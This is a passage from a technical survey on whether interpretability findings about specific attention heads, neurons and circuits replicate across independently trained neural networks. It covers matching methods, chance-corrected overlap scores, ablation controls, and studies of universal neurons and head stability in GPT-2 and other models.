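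However, the loss barrier came close to zero only after the researchers rescaled the outputs to correct for the shrinking. The effect disappeared in the convolutional networks with weaker weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and the experiments covered only small image datasets. The results also leave open whether parts of one run had counterparts at other indices in the other run. Still, they show that a low barrier is not evidence for the particular pairs used to obtain it.

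The barrier can also be small even when mixing the weights destroys the one capability that matters. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires identifying an indirect object, and losing this ability raises the loss on each such token by 3 units. The average loss rises by only 0.0003, so anyone looking at the barrier would conclude that the networks match.

A high barrier is also ambiguous. The runs may rely on different features of the data, as earlier work cited in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) found for some models. But even when the neurons correspond, activity in a mixed network can shrink from layer to layer, as Horioka and colleagues mention. In a transformer, the heads may also match while the estimated rotation is slightly wrong.

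### Networks whose neurons are not interchangeable

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) gave each neuron a distinct identity from the start by freezing some of its incoming weights at random values, with a different pattern of frozen weights for each neuron. They made the frozen values much larger than the usual starting weights. Swapping two neurons would then change the network's function, because the frozen weights can't move with them. Both runs in a pair had the same frozen weights but otherwise trained independently.

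This is a useful control because, if reordering is the main cause of the barrier between ordinary networks, the barrier should largely disappear here without any matching. The table shows midpoint barriers for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and for a network that classifies papers in a citation graph.

| | Ordinary, no matching | Ordinary, Git Re-Basin | Frozen weights, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|
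| Image classifier | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Same, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Citation network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The barrier nearly vanished in two of the three cases and fell by more than two-thirds in the third. Freezing the weights also worked better than matching ordinary networks, perhaps because Git Re-Basin doesn't always find the best order. But Lim and colleagues report that the trained weights of two networks with frozen weights were often about as far apart as those of ordinary networks, so even here a low barrier did not mean that the weights had converged to the same values.

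Removing the symmetry does not always determine which neuron learns which feature. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same design with the frozen weights set to zero. Each neuron still had its own pattern of missing connections, so reordering the neurons was no longer a symmetry. Yet the barrier between unmatched runs stayed high for simple fully connected networks, and activation matching reduced it about as well as in ordinary networks. A given feature evidently still formed in different neurons in different runs.

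Their explanation is that real data vary in far fewer ways than there are inputs. A neuron that gets no input from one pixel can often recover its value from the neighboring pixels, so it can still learn any feature the others can. Large frozen weights change this because they let a neuron learn some features with small trained weights but require large ones for others. Since training tends to favor small weights, each feature tends to be learned by the neuron that can do so with small trained weights.

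Bürgin and colleagues also measured location directly, which the barrier can't be used to do. They calculated the total correlation between neurons with the same index in two runs and compared it with the totals for the best possible pairing and for random pairings. As they increased the size of the frozen weights, the same-index total came close to the best possible one, while the totals for random pairings stayed much lower. A localization by neuron index could therefore replicate in these networks.

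How well this works depends on the data. With large frozen weights and artificial data that varied in only 2 dimensions, averaging two unmatched runs lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32, although each figure comes from only two pairs of networks. In low-dimensional data, many neurons can easily take over each other's features. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that strongly frozen weights limit which features a network can learn. These networks are therefore more useful as a test case for matching methods than as a model for training language models.

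### Fitting the matching and testing the capability

Neither a high total similarity nor a low barrier guarantees that a particular head has the right counterpart, so the researcher has to test that head. The researcher should fit the matching on general data, then test the localized capability on data not used for the matching.

For the name-copying heads, the researcher removes any sentences that resemble the test set from the general text, then records which heads correspond to 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 before patching them on the indirect-object sentences. The researcher also patches other heads from the same layers for comparison.

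If she fitted the matching on the indirect-object sentences instead, it would tend to pair heads that are active during that task in both runs. Patching them would almost certainly have some effect. Learned matching carries a similar risk because it chooses the alignment using the mixed network's loss. If the training data for the matching include the task, good performance on the task is no longer independent evidence.

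Using plenty of general text also guards against accidental matches. If two heads are unrelated, their correlation over 20 independent prompts will typically differ from zero by about 0.23, and the best of 144 unrelated candidates will usually exceed 0.5 by chance. Over thousands of varied passages, chance correlations are much smaller, so a correlation of 0.5 begins to be evidence that two heads are related.

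## Scoring the agreement and reading a failure

Suppose a localization method identifies 16 important heads in run A and 16 in run B, and a researcher has matched each head in run A to a counterpart in run B. To score the agreement, she replaces each head on run A's list with its counterpart and counts how many of the counterparts are also on run B's list. To test the same-index claim, she compares the two lists directly, without the replacement. In both cases, she also needs to know what score to expect by chance and how high the score could be, given that the method can produce different lists when repeated on the same network.

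### The chance level

The Jaccard index is the number of components that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct components across both lists. Two lists of 16 heads that share 4 have a Jaccard index of 4/28, or 0.14.

To find the chance level, suppose both lists are random sets of K components out of N. Each component on the first list has a probability of K/N of being on the second, so the expected overlap is K · K/N = K²/N. The two lists together then contain about 2K − K²/N different components. Dividing the overlap by this total gives

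(K²/N) / (2K − K²/N) = K/(2N − K).

For lists of 16 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the chance level is 16/272, or about 0.06. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the error is small here. The chance level rises with the length of the lists, and two random lists that each contain half the heads would score about 0.33.

Statisticians met this problem earlier in feature selection, where a program chooses the most useful input variables for a prediction. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed a score based on the size of the overlap, corrected for chance. If two lists each contain K of the N components and share r of them, the score is (r − K²/N)/(K − K²/N), which is 0 when the overlap equals what chance would produce and 1 when the lists are identical.

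### Which components chance could have picked

The chance level depends on N, the number of heads eligible for selection, which the analyst must choose. Suppose we select 10 heads in each of two runs, and 3 indices appear in both sets. If both sets were drawn at random from the N heads, the probability of exactly r shared indices would be C(10, r) · C(N − 10, 10 − r)/C(N, 10), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

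| Heads that chance could pick | Expected overlap | Probability of 3 or more shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| The 48 heads in four layers | 2.1 | 0.34 |

The same-index claim requires the two runs to use the same heads, but the first row is evidence only that they use the same layers. The overlap looks like a replication when compared with chance across all 144 heads, but if both lists lie entirely in the same four layers, an overlap of this size would happen by chance about a third of the time.

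Even the second row may overstate the agreement. Suppose both runs have 7 of their 10 heads in layer 9 and one in each of the other three layers. Since a layer has 12 heads, the expected overlap by chance is 7 · 7/12 + 3 · 1/12, or about 4.3. An overlap of 3 is below that. It is safest to shuffle the heads within each layer many times, which keeps the number of listed heads per layer the same, and see how often the shuffled lists overlap at least as much as the real ones. The same shuffling works for matched counterparts if the matching only pairs heads within a layer.

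### Correcting for within-network variation

The agreement between repeated searches on one network is a practical ceiling for the agreement between two runs. The corrected score is

(cross-run agreement − chance) / (repeat agreement − chance).

If repeated searches agree at a Jaccard index of 0.40, the two runs agree at 0.35 and chance is 0.06, the corrected score is 0.29/0.34, or about 85%. Most of the gap between 0.35 and perfect agreement comes from the method.

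With a more consistent method, the same 0.35 would be a bad result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jaccard scores between 0.8 and 1.0 for circuit searches repeated with three seeds and different subsets of the data. The models were not retrained, so these scores are ceilings for agreement across training runs. Against a ceiling of 0.9, a cross-run agreement of 0.35 would be only about 35% of the attainable range.

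Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used a ceiling of this kind to compare different searches on one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked its heads by how much attention each sent to the relevant part of an image and kept the top 100. Searches on two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. When they measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, the median overlap fell to 49. They divided this by the split-half ceiling and got 0.50. Since 100 heads are about 9% of the model's heads, two random lists would share about 9, and subtracting 9 from both the overlap and the ceiling lowers the ratio to about 0.45. A researcher comparing two runs therefore has to use the same search settings for both.

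When repeat agreement is close to chance, small errors can change the corrected score greatly. With a repeat agreement of 0.10, a cross-run agreement of 0.08 and a chance level of 0.06, the corrected score is 50%, but an error of 0.02 in the cross-run figure could make it 0% or 100%. The repeated searches should also differ in the same ways as the cross-run searches. If each repeat uses new prompts but both runs are searched on the same prompts, the ceiling will be too low. One run may also give more consistent results than the other, so it is best to measure repeat agreement in both and report the raw numbers along with the corrected score.

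### Three sources of false agreement

A score can be well above chance even though the localization has not replicated. The simplest reason is that the researcher tried many comparisons and reported the best. An overlap of 3 or more among 144 heads has a probability of about 0.02 by chance, but if the researcher tries 20 independent combinations of cutoff, prompt set and method, the probability that at least one produces such an overlap is about 0.33.

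The usual protection is to choose components on one set of data and score them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on half of the 200 examples, picked the five with the largest effects, and measured them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, so its probability fell by about a third. In 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average effect was 0.03, and no draw had as large an effect as the chosen five. The same protection works across runs if the researcher fixes the cutoff and the matching rule on one pair of runs and applies them unchanged to the others.

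False agreement can also arise because many heads are alike. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that in three models with about a billion active parameters, between 54% and 78% of heads attended mainly to the first token of the text. If a head in run A has a similarity of 0.80 with its counterpart in run B but 0.78 with the average head in that counterpart's layer, the match is very weak evidence that the two heads correspond. Researchers should therefore report how much more similar the counterpart is than the other candidates.

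A component that matters for every task is the hardest case to detect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani examined this by studying the consistency and specificity of circuits in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, science questions and IOI. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

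These circuits did well by the usual criteria, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The median share of an example's components that belonged to the task's circuit was 89%, and for most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. On average, though, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy when Li and Subramani removed its own circuit than when they removed one of the other five. With a second search method, relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points.

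The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas two random tenths of a model's components would score about 0.05. Oddly, the circuits that the two search methods found for the same task overlapped far less, at 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

This is a particular problem for comparisons between runs, because a transformer layer has many interchangeable heads but only one MLP, so "the MLP in layer 5" refers to the same position in every run. If the model from every run depends on its early MLP layers for everything, the circuits of two runs will overlap well above chance even if their attention heads solve the task in completely different ways.

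A better baseline is the overlap between circuits for different tasks. If run A's IOI circuit overlaps with run B's IOI circuit at 0.55 and with run B's addition circuit at 0.53, these scores provide almost no evidence that the IOI mechanism replicated. Scoring heads and MLP layers separately also makes sense.

Smaller units don't fully solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But a median of only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example belonged to the task's circuit. When the neurons that matter vary this much between examples in one network, a researcher has few consistent ones to look for in another.

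### Ablating the counterparts

Overlap scores depend on where the researcher cuts off the lists. A more direct check is to ablate the counterparts in run B and see whether it loses the capability. The damage needs two comparisons, both with the same number of components. One is with random components from the same layers, and the other is with the best components that a new search can find in run B. With D for the damage to the capability, the result can be expressed as

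(D_counterparts − D_random) / (D_best − D_random).

Suppose removing the three counterparts of the name-copying heads lowers run B's logit difference by 40%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowers it by 5% on average, and removing the best three heads from a new search lowers it by 60%. After subtracting the 5% expected by chance from the 40% and the 60%, the counterparts' effect is 35/55, or about 64%, of the best heads' effect. The researcher should choose the best heads on one set of prompts and measure all three figures on another, so that the heads from the new search don't have an unfair advantage.

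The random comparison needs many draws. Kadir and Sonntag tested whether forcing a set of heads to attend to one part of an image would steer the model's answer toward it. Their sets of 100 chosen heads scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single draw could have made the chosen heads look very effective or useless. They note that two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set.

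Xu ran into the same problem in Pythia 1B, on a test where the model had to continue a repeated pair of tokens. The intact model was right 4% of the time. Removing one random set of heads raised this to 36%, but accuracy averaged only 8% across eight more random sets, ranging from under 1% to 28%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the large increase.

If b of R random sets do at least as much damage as the counterparts, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). With one random set, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Kadir and Sonntag used 250 sets for their two most important comparisons because they had to correct for testing 12 kinds of search.

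Random sets can also be too similar to the heads under test. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Xu removed four heads that complete repeated sequences, and accuracy on the repetition test fell from 4.8% to zero. Removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it to 1.3%, which Xu attributes to the many similar heads in those layers. A small difference from the random sets can therefore mean that the counterparts are unimportant or that other heads in their layers do related work. Testing the model on an unrelated task with the same heads removed helps detect general damage. Huang's five heads easily passed the comparison with random heads, but removing them also lowered the model's arithmetic scores. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

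Accuracy is a poor measure of ablation damage when it is near 0 or 100%. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. For the check to be valid, the code must also remove the head's output before the layer's output matrix mixes it with that of the other heads. Huang found existing code that instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after this mixing. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

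Xu's experiment with six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model shows how leaving out a control can change the conclusion. The models learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In the first seed, removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In a second seed, Xu's method selected four heads in layers 6 and 7, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 in the second seed cut accuracy about as much, to 25%.

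Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four layer-0 heads. Such a match would be unlikely by chance, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four layer-0 heads harms the second seed, but Xu reports no random layer-0 control for that seed. A figure caption in the same paper also gives the effect of removing one seed's heads from another as zero, which conflicts with these numbers.

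### Counting runs

Suppose a researcher tests three counterpart heads in each of five new runs, and 12 of the 15 pass. If these were 15 independent observations, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true success rate would be 56%. But heads in one run share a training history and often depend on one another. The 12 successes might come from four runs in which all three heads passed and one in which none did. Counting each run as one observation gives four successes in five, which lowers the bound to 34%.

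Testing an ablation on thousands of prompts can give a very precise estimate of its effect in run B, but it provides no information about run C. Researchers should therefore calculate one score per run and base their error bars on the variation between runs.

Using run A as the reference in every comparison is also risky. If run A is unusual, all the comparisons will fail, and the researcher may conclude that no two runs agree. Treating each run as the reference in turn would show whether the other runs agree among themselves.

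### Why a replication fails

A low score can have several causes, and only some of them mean that the runs work differently. The easiest to rule out is that run B lacks the capability, as did some of the small Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested. Ablating heads in such a run will seem harmless because there is no capability to damage.

The method may also be unstable. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call a selection method unstable if a small change in the data greatly changes the chosen set. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that even changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer led it to find substantially different circuits in the same network.

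If several parts can do the same job, removing one will have little effect. In Xu's first seed, removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total. Removing all four together lowered it by 69. A check that ablated only one counterpart could easily have missed the mechanism.

A real difference in mechanism is the hardest cause of a failed replication to establish. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

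But the number of components can depend on the cutoff. The five retrained GPT-2 models each needed two heads under one threshold, but some needed three under a stricter one. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, although accuracy hardly changed. A difference in number is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism unless the components also do different jobs.

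A matching error can also look like a different mechanism, because the counterparts have no effect even though other heads in run B do the same job. The researcher should check what the heads found in the new search do before concluding that the mechanism has changed.

| Cause of the failure | Observation that distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| Capability absent | Run B fails the task on new prompts before anything has been ablated. |
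| Index merely relabelled | Heads at other indices in run B do the same job, and ablating them does about as much damage as ablating the best heads from a new search. |
| Method unstable | Repeated searches on the same run agree little better than chance, even though the run performs the task well. |
| Capability spread over redundant parts | Ablating any one part does little, but ablating several together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. |
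| Mechanism truly different | Repeated searches find the same components in run B, and ablating them removes the capability, but they attend to different tokens or use different signals from those in run A. |

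## Results for neurons and attention heads

Most studies of individual components run several trained networks on the same inputs and look for components that behave alike. Few then ablate the matching components to check whether a particular capability depends on them. The results are therefore better evidence about how many components have counterparts in other networks than about how often a localization replicates.

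### Units in image classifiers

The comparison of single units across runs goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which uses that term for cases where separately trained networks learn largely the same features. The researchers trained an image classifier four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with different starting weights each time. All four networks reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

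The classifier had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a feature such as an edge anywhere in the image. The original design split some layers between two graphics chips, which divided the units into artificial groups. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping would have to come from training.

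They recorded each unit's output on the validation images and correlated it with the output of every unit in the same layer of a second network. They then paired the units in two ways, first by giving each unit its best partner, even if several units shared one, and then by finding the best one-to-one assignment. The table shows how many units in one network had no partner in another with a correlation above 0.5.

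| Convolutional layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. In layer 4, only about 30 of the 384 units had a partner that passed the cutoff. The cutoff is lenient, since a unit with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variation. A localization to a single unit in layer 4 would usually have had no counterpart in that layer of the second network.

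Using correlation to match neurons doesn't seem to explain the failures. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, and got similar results. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Many of the units with the worst matches in the one-to-one assignment had a good match when several units could share one. This may be because the networks use different numbers of units for the same kind of content. If one network has six units that respond to faces and the other has five, one of the six must be matched with an almost unrelated unit.

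Li and colleagues therefore tested whether a few units together could match a unit that had no single counterpart in the other network. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all 256 could (an error of 0.39 compared with 0.37). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units gave an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for all 96. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them among units differently. In these two layers, a localization to a small group of units could therefore replicate even when a localization to a single unit in that group does not.

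The mapping worked poorly in layers 3 to 5. Its error there was between 0.43 and 0.48 with no penalty, and about 0.5 with the strongest penalty, which presumably left almost no connections. Different networks may have different features in these layers, or the mapping may have been poorly trained. In layer 4, a mild penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, although the unpenalized mapping could have used the same weights. Training had therefore probably not found the best unpenalized mapping, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the later layers have in common.

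### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of language models. They recorded the activations of every MLP neuron in the five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small and the five of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens of text. At each size, they took one run as the reference and looked for the best match for each of its neurons in each of the other four runs, across all layers.

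GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and with so many candidates even a neuron without a real counterpart will find a partner with some correlation. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with a baseline. They multiplied the activity of each layer by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with an equal number of random mixtures of neurons, and found the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

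ϱ_i = (1/|M|) · Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j) ],

where M is the set of other runs, ρ(i, j) is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j in run m, and ρ̄(i, j) is its correlation with mixture j. If random mixtures matched as well as neurons do, the excess would be zero, and there would be no reason to treat single neurons as the units that recur.

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average correlation of 0.85 for its best partners and 0.25 for its best mixtures would have an excess of 0.60 and pass. A neuron with averages of 0.95 and 0.50 would have an excess of 0.45 and fail, although its counterparts are nearly perfect. The test can therefore miss neurons that have a clear counterpart, especially if they respond to something that many other neurons in the layer also respond to.

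Only 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) in the reference run of GPT-2 medium passed. The share was about the same in Pythia with 160 million parameters (1.26%) but much higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%), which surprised the researchers. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,530 passed. That is more than in GPT-2 medium, which has nearly three times as many neurons, so the number of neurons with counterparts evidently doesn't increase in proportion to model size.

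Neurons that had a close match in one run usually had one in all of them. For the universal neurons, the best correlation averaged only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, even though Gurnee and colleagues did not restrict the search to one layer, which is evidence that a neuron's approximate depth replicates across runs.

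The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally responded very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Before the activation function, the output of a typical non-universal neuron roughly followed a bell curve. Universal neurons also had larger weights. Because training penalized large weights, this suggests that the neurons were useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

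Many of these neurons have a role that is easy to describe. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. The activation of others depends only on the current token's position in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons affect later parts of the network. One neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. In the late layers, many neurons each make a set of related tokens more or less likely, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Some neurons change the model's overall confidence in its next-token prediction. Others change how much an attention head attends to the first token of the text, which in practice turns the head on or off.

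A randomly chosen neuron in GPT-2 medium has about a 1 in 80 chance of having a counterpart by this test. Published localizations probably replicate more often than that, because researchers tend to publish findings about neurons with a clear role, and universal neurons usually have one. How much more often depends on what share of neurons with a clear role are universal, which we can't infer from the share of universal neurons that have a clear role.

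### When universal neurons form and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed these neurons through training in the five runs of GPT-2 small. They examined each run at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through). They used 5 million tokens and calculated the excess correlation separately for each pair of runs. The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed at each of three cutoffs.

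| Training step | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons present at step 300,000 must have formed quite early, since the share had already reached 4.74% a quarter of the way through training. The study includes no earlier checkpoint, so we can't determine from it when they first appeared. The table also shows that moving the cutoff by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the headline share, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no cutoff is correct in principle.

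More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. These figures probably understate how stable the neurons are, because a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. They also don't show that particular pairs of neurons stay together, since a neuron counts as persistent even if its best partner at the later checkpoint is a different neuron.

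Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting those neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially and raised the loss. Setting the outputs of all the non-universal neurons to zero reportedly had very little effect. The researchers conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the models have learned.

The second half of this result is hard to believe. Non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the total, so the result implies that GPT-2 small would work almost as well with only a twentieth of its MLP neurons. Non-universal neurons are also active more often than universal ones, so setting them to zero should disrupt the model more. Someone should repeat this experiment before others rely on it.

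More ordinary factors might also explain why removing the universal neurons did so much damage. The effect was far larger in the first layer than anywhere else, so it may partly reflect how much the model depends on that layer. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, and removing a neuron with large weights tends to change the output more, whether or not it has a counterpart. A better control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similarly sized weights from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues don't describe such a control.

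### Attention heads in 1,210 runs

Bali and colleagues made the largest comparison of attention heads across seeds, with 1,210 training runs covering 26 kinds of language model. Of these kinds, 24 were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, either with or without MLP layers, and one of two versions of the Adam optimizer. They trained 50 runs of each on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two kinds had the architecture of GPT-2 small, one for each version of the optimizer, and they trained five runs of each on 9 billion tokens.

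They compared heads by their attention patterns on 100 short prompts, most of them beginnings of stories, dialogues, lists and other kinds of text. For each prompt, they wrote a head's attention pattern as one long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of two heads. The stability of head i in a reference run is

S_i = average over runs n of { max over heads j of [ average over prompts p of cos(A_i(p), A_j(p)) ] },

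where A_i(p) is the attention pattern of head i on prompt p, and j ranges over the heads in the same layer of run n. A head has a stability of 1 if every other run contains a head with an identical pattern in that layer.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, Bali and colleagues found that average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last. The other deep models showed the same dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also larger in deeper models.

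When the researchers let a head match any head in the network, stability rose only slightly, so middle-layer heads moving to other layers does not explain the dip. Most best matches were still in the same layer, although those of middle-layer heads were more often in neighboring layers. This fits the evidence from neurons that depth carries over between runs better than exact position does.

### Testing the measure of head stability

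These scores are hard to interpret because a head can have a close match in another network without having a specific counterpart there. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of a single network, and found that they were much more alike in early and late layers than in middle ones. A good match is therefore easiest to find in the early and late layers, which are also the most stable.

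The following made-up figures show why this matters.

| | Layer of similar heads | Layer of distinct heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best match in the other run | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average match with the layer's other heads | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The layer of similar heads has the higher stability, but almost any head in the other run would match just as well. In the layer of distinct heads, the best match is imperfect but clearly better than the alternatives. The middle layers of real models have the lowest stability, but they may contain the heads that are easiest to identify in another run. Bali and colleagues report both stability and the resemblance between heads, but they don't subtract one from the other or compare the best match with a chance level.

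Each head's score is based on its best match, so it also depends on the number of candidates. A head in a layer of 16 has twice as many chances of a close match as a head in a layer of 8. This may explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer.

The length of the prompt has a similar effect. A head that attends only to the previous token does a completely different job from one that attends only to the first token. But the first token can attend only to itself, and for the second token the previous token is the first one, so the two heads' patterns are identical for the first two tokens of any prompt. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their patterns is 2/n, which is 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

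Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. They interpret this as longer prompts allowing more differences between runs in how tokens interact. That may be right, but short prompts also raise the similarity of unrelated heads, as the example shows. Results from longer prompts should therefore better indicate whether two heads correspond.

### Weight decay and the residual stream

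Half of the models used the Adam optimizer and half used AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights. AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, but it made little difference in shallow models with MLP layers. Models trained with the two optimizers predicted text about equally well.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They report the correlation between query weight size and stability for each of the 26 kinds of model. Eight of these kinds have only two layers, which give two data points, so the correlation is always 1 or −1 however strong the relationship is. The other 18 correlations are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The AdamW experiment is better evidence that large weights contribute to instability,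 because the researchers changed the training and observed the result.

However, weight decay might raise the score without making each head's role more consistent across runs. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its attention score for the first is higher by 4. The first token then gets 98% of the attention. If the query and key weights are both halved, the difference falls to 1 and the share to 73%. Smaller weights therefore spread attention more evenly, which makes heads look alike. Ruling this out would require checking whether AdamW also made the heads within each layer more similar to each other. If it did, some of the improvement would not make it easier to find a specific head's counterpart in another run.

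The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared it across runs with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar vectors in one run also have similar vectors in the other. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the result, so CKA can compare runs that use different coordinates. The choice of optimizer had no major effect on the stream's stability.

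This finding would help explain how runs with different heads can produce similar outputs, since different heads could add up to nearly the same total. But the stream was measured with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity. These are on different scales, so the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 has no clear meaning. Bali and colleagues themselves warn that CKA can be misleading for comparisons between seeds. A fairer test would apply CKA to the outputs of the heads as well. Even if the stream is more stable, this doesn't show that a localization to a head replicates. It suggests that researchers might do better to make claims about what the stream contains at a given depth.

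### Are unstable heads the important ones?

Many localizations would fail to replicate if the heads that matter most were also the ones that vary most between runs. To test this, Bali and colleagues removed each head of the reference run in turn by setting its output to zero, and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on their 100 prompts. For each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability.

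The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers. Bali and colleagues conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth, though their lay summary for the conference version limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

The cautious version fits the evidence better. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 in absolute value in a layer with eight heads, or about 0.58 with twelve. A small correlation in one layer of one run is therefore almost no evidence on its own, and the case depends on whether the trend across layers holds in many models.

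The measure of importance is also very general, because it is based on how much perplexity rises on 100 varied prompts when a head is removed. Removing a head that the model uses for many kinds of text will raise perplexity more than removing one that only identifies indirect objects, even if the second head is essential for that one task. These results therefore don't show whether the heads behind a particular capability are stable.

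### Heads that attend to the previous token

A different approach is to define one job in advance and look for heads that do it in every run. Trott did this for what he calls 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. He scored each head by the average share of attention it gives to the previous token:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n,

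where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h gives from token i to token j. He applied this to nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using sentences from ten English stories.

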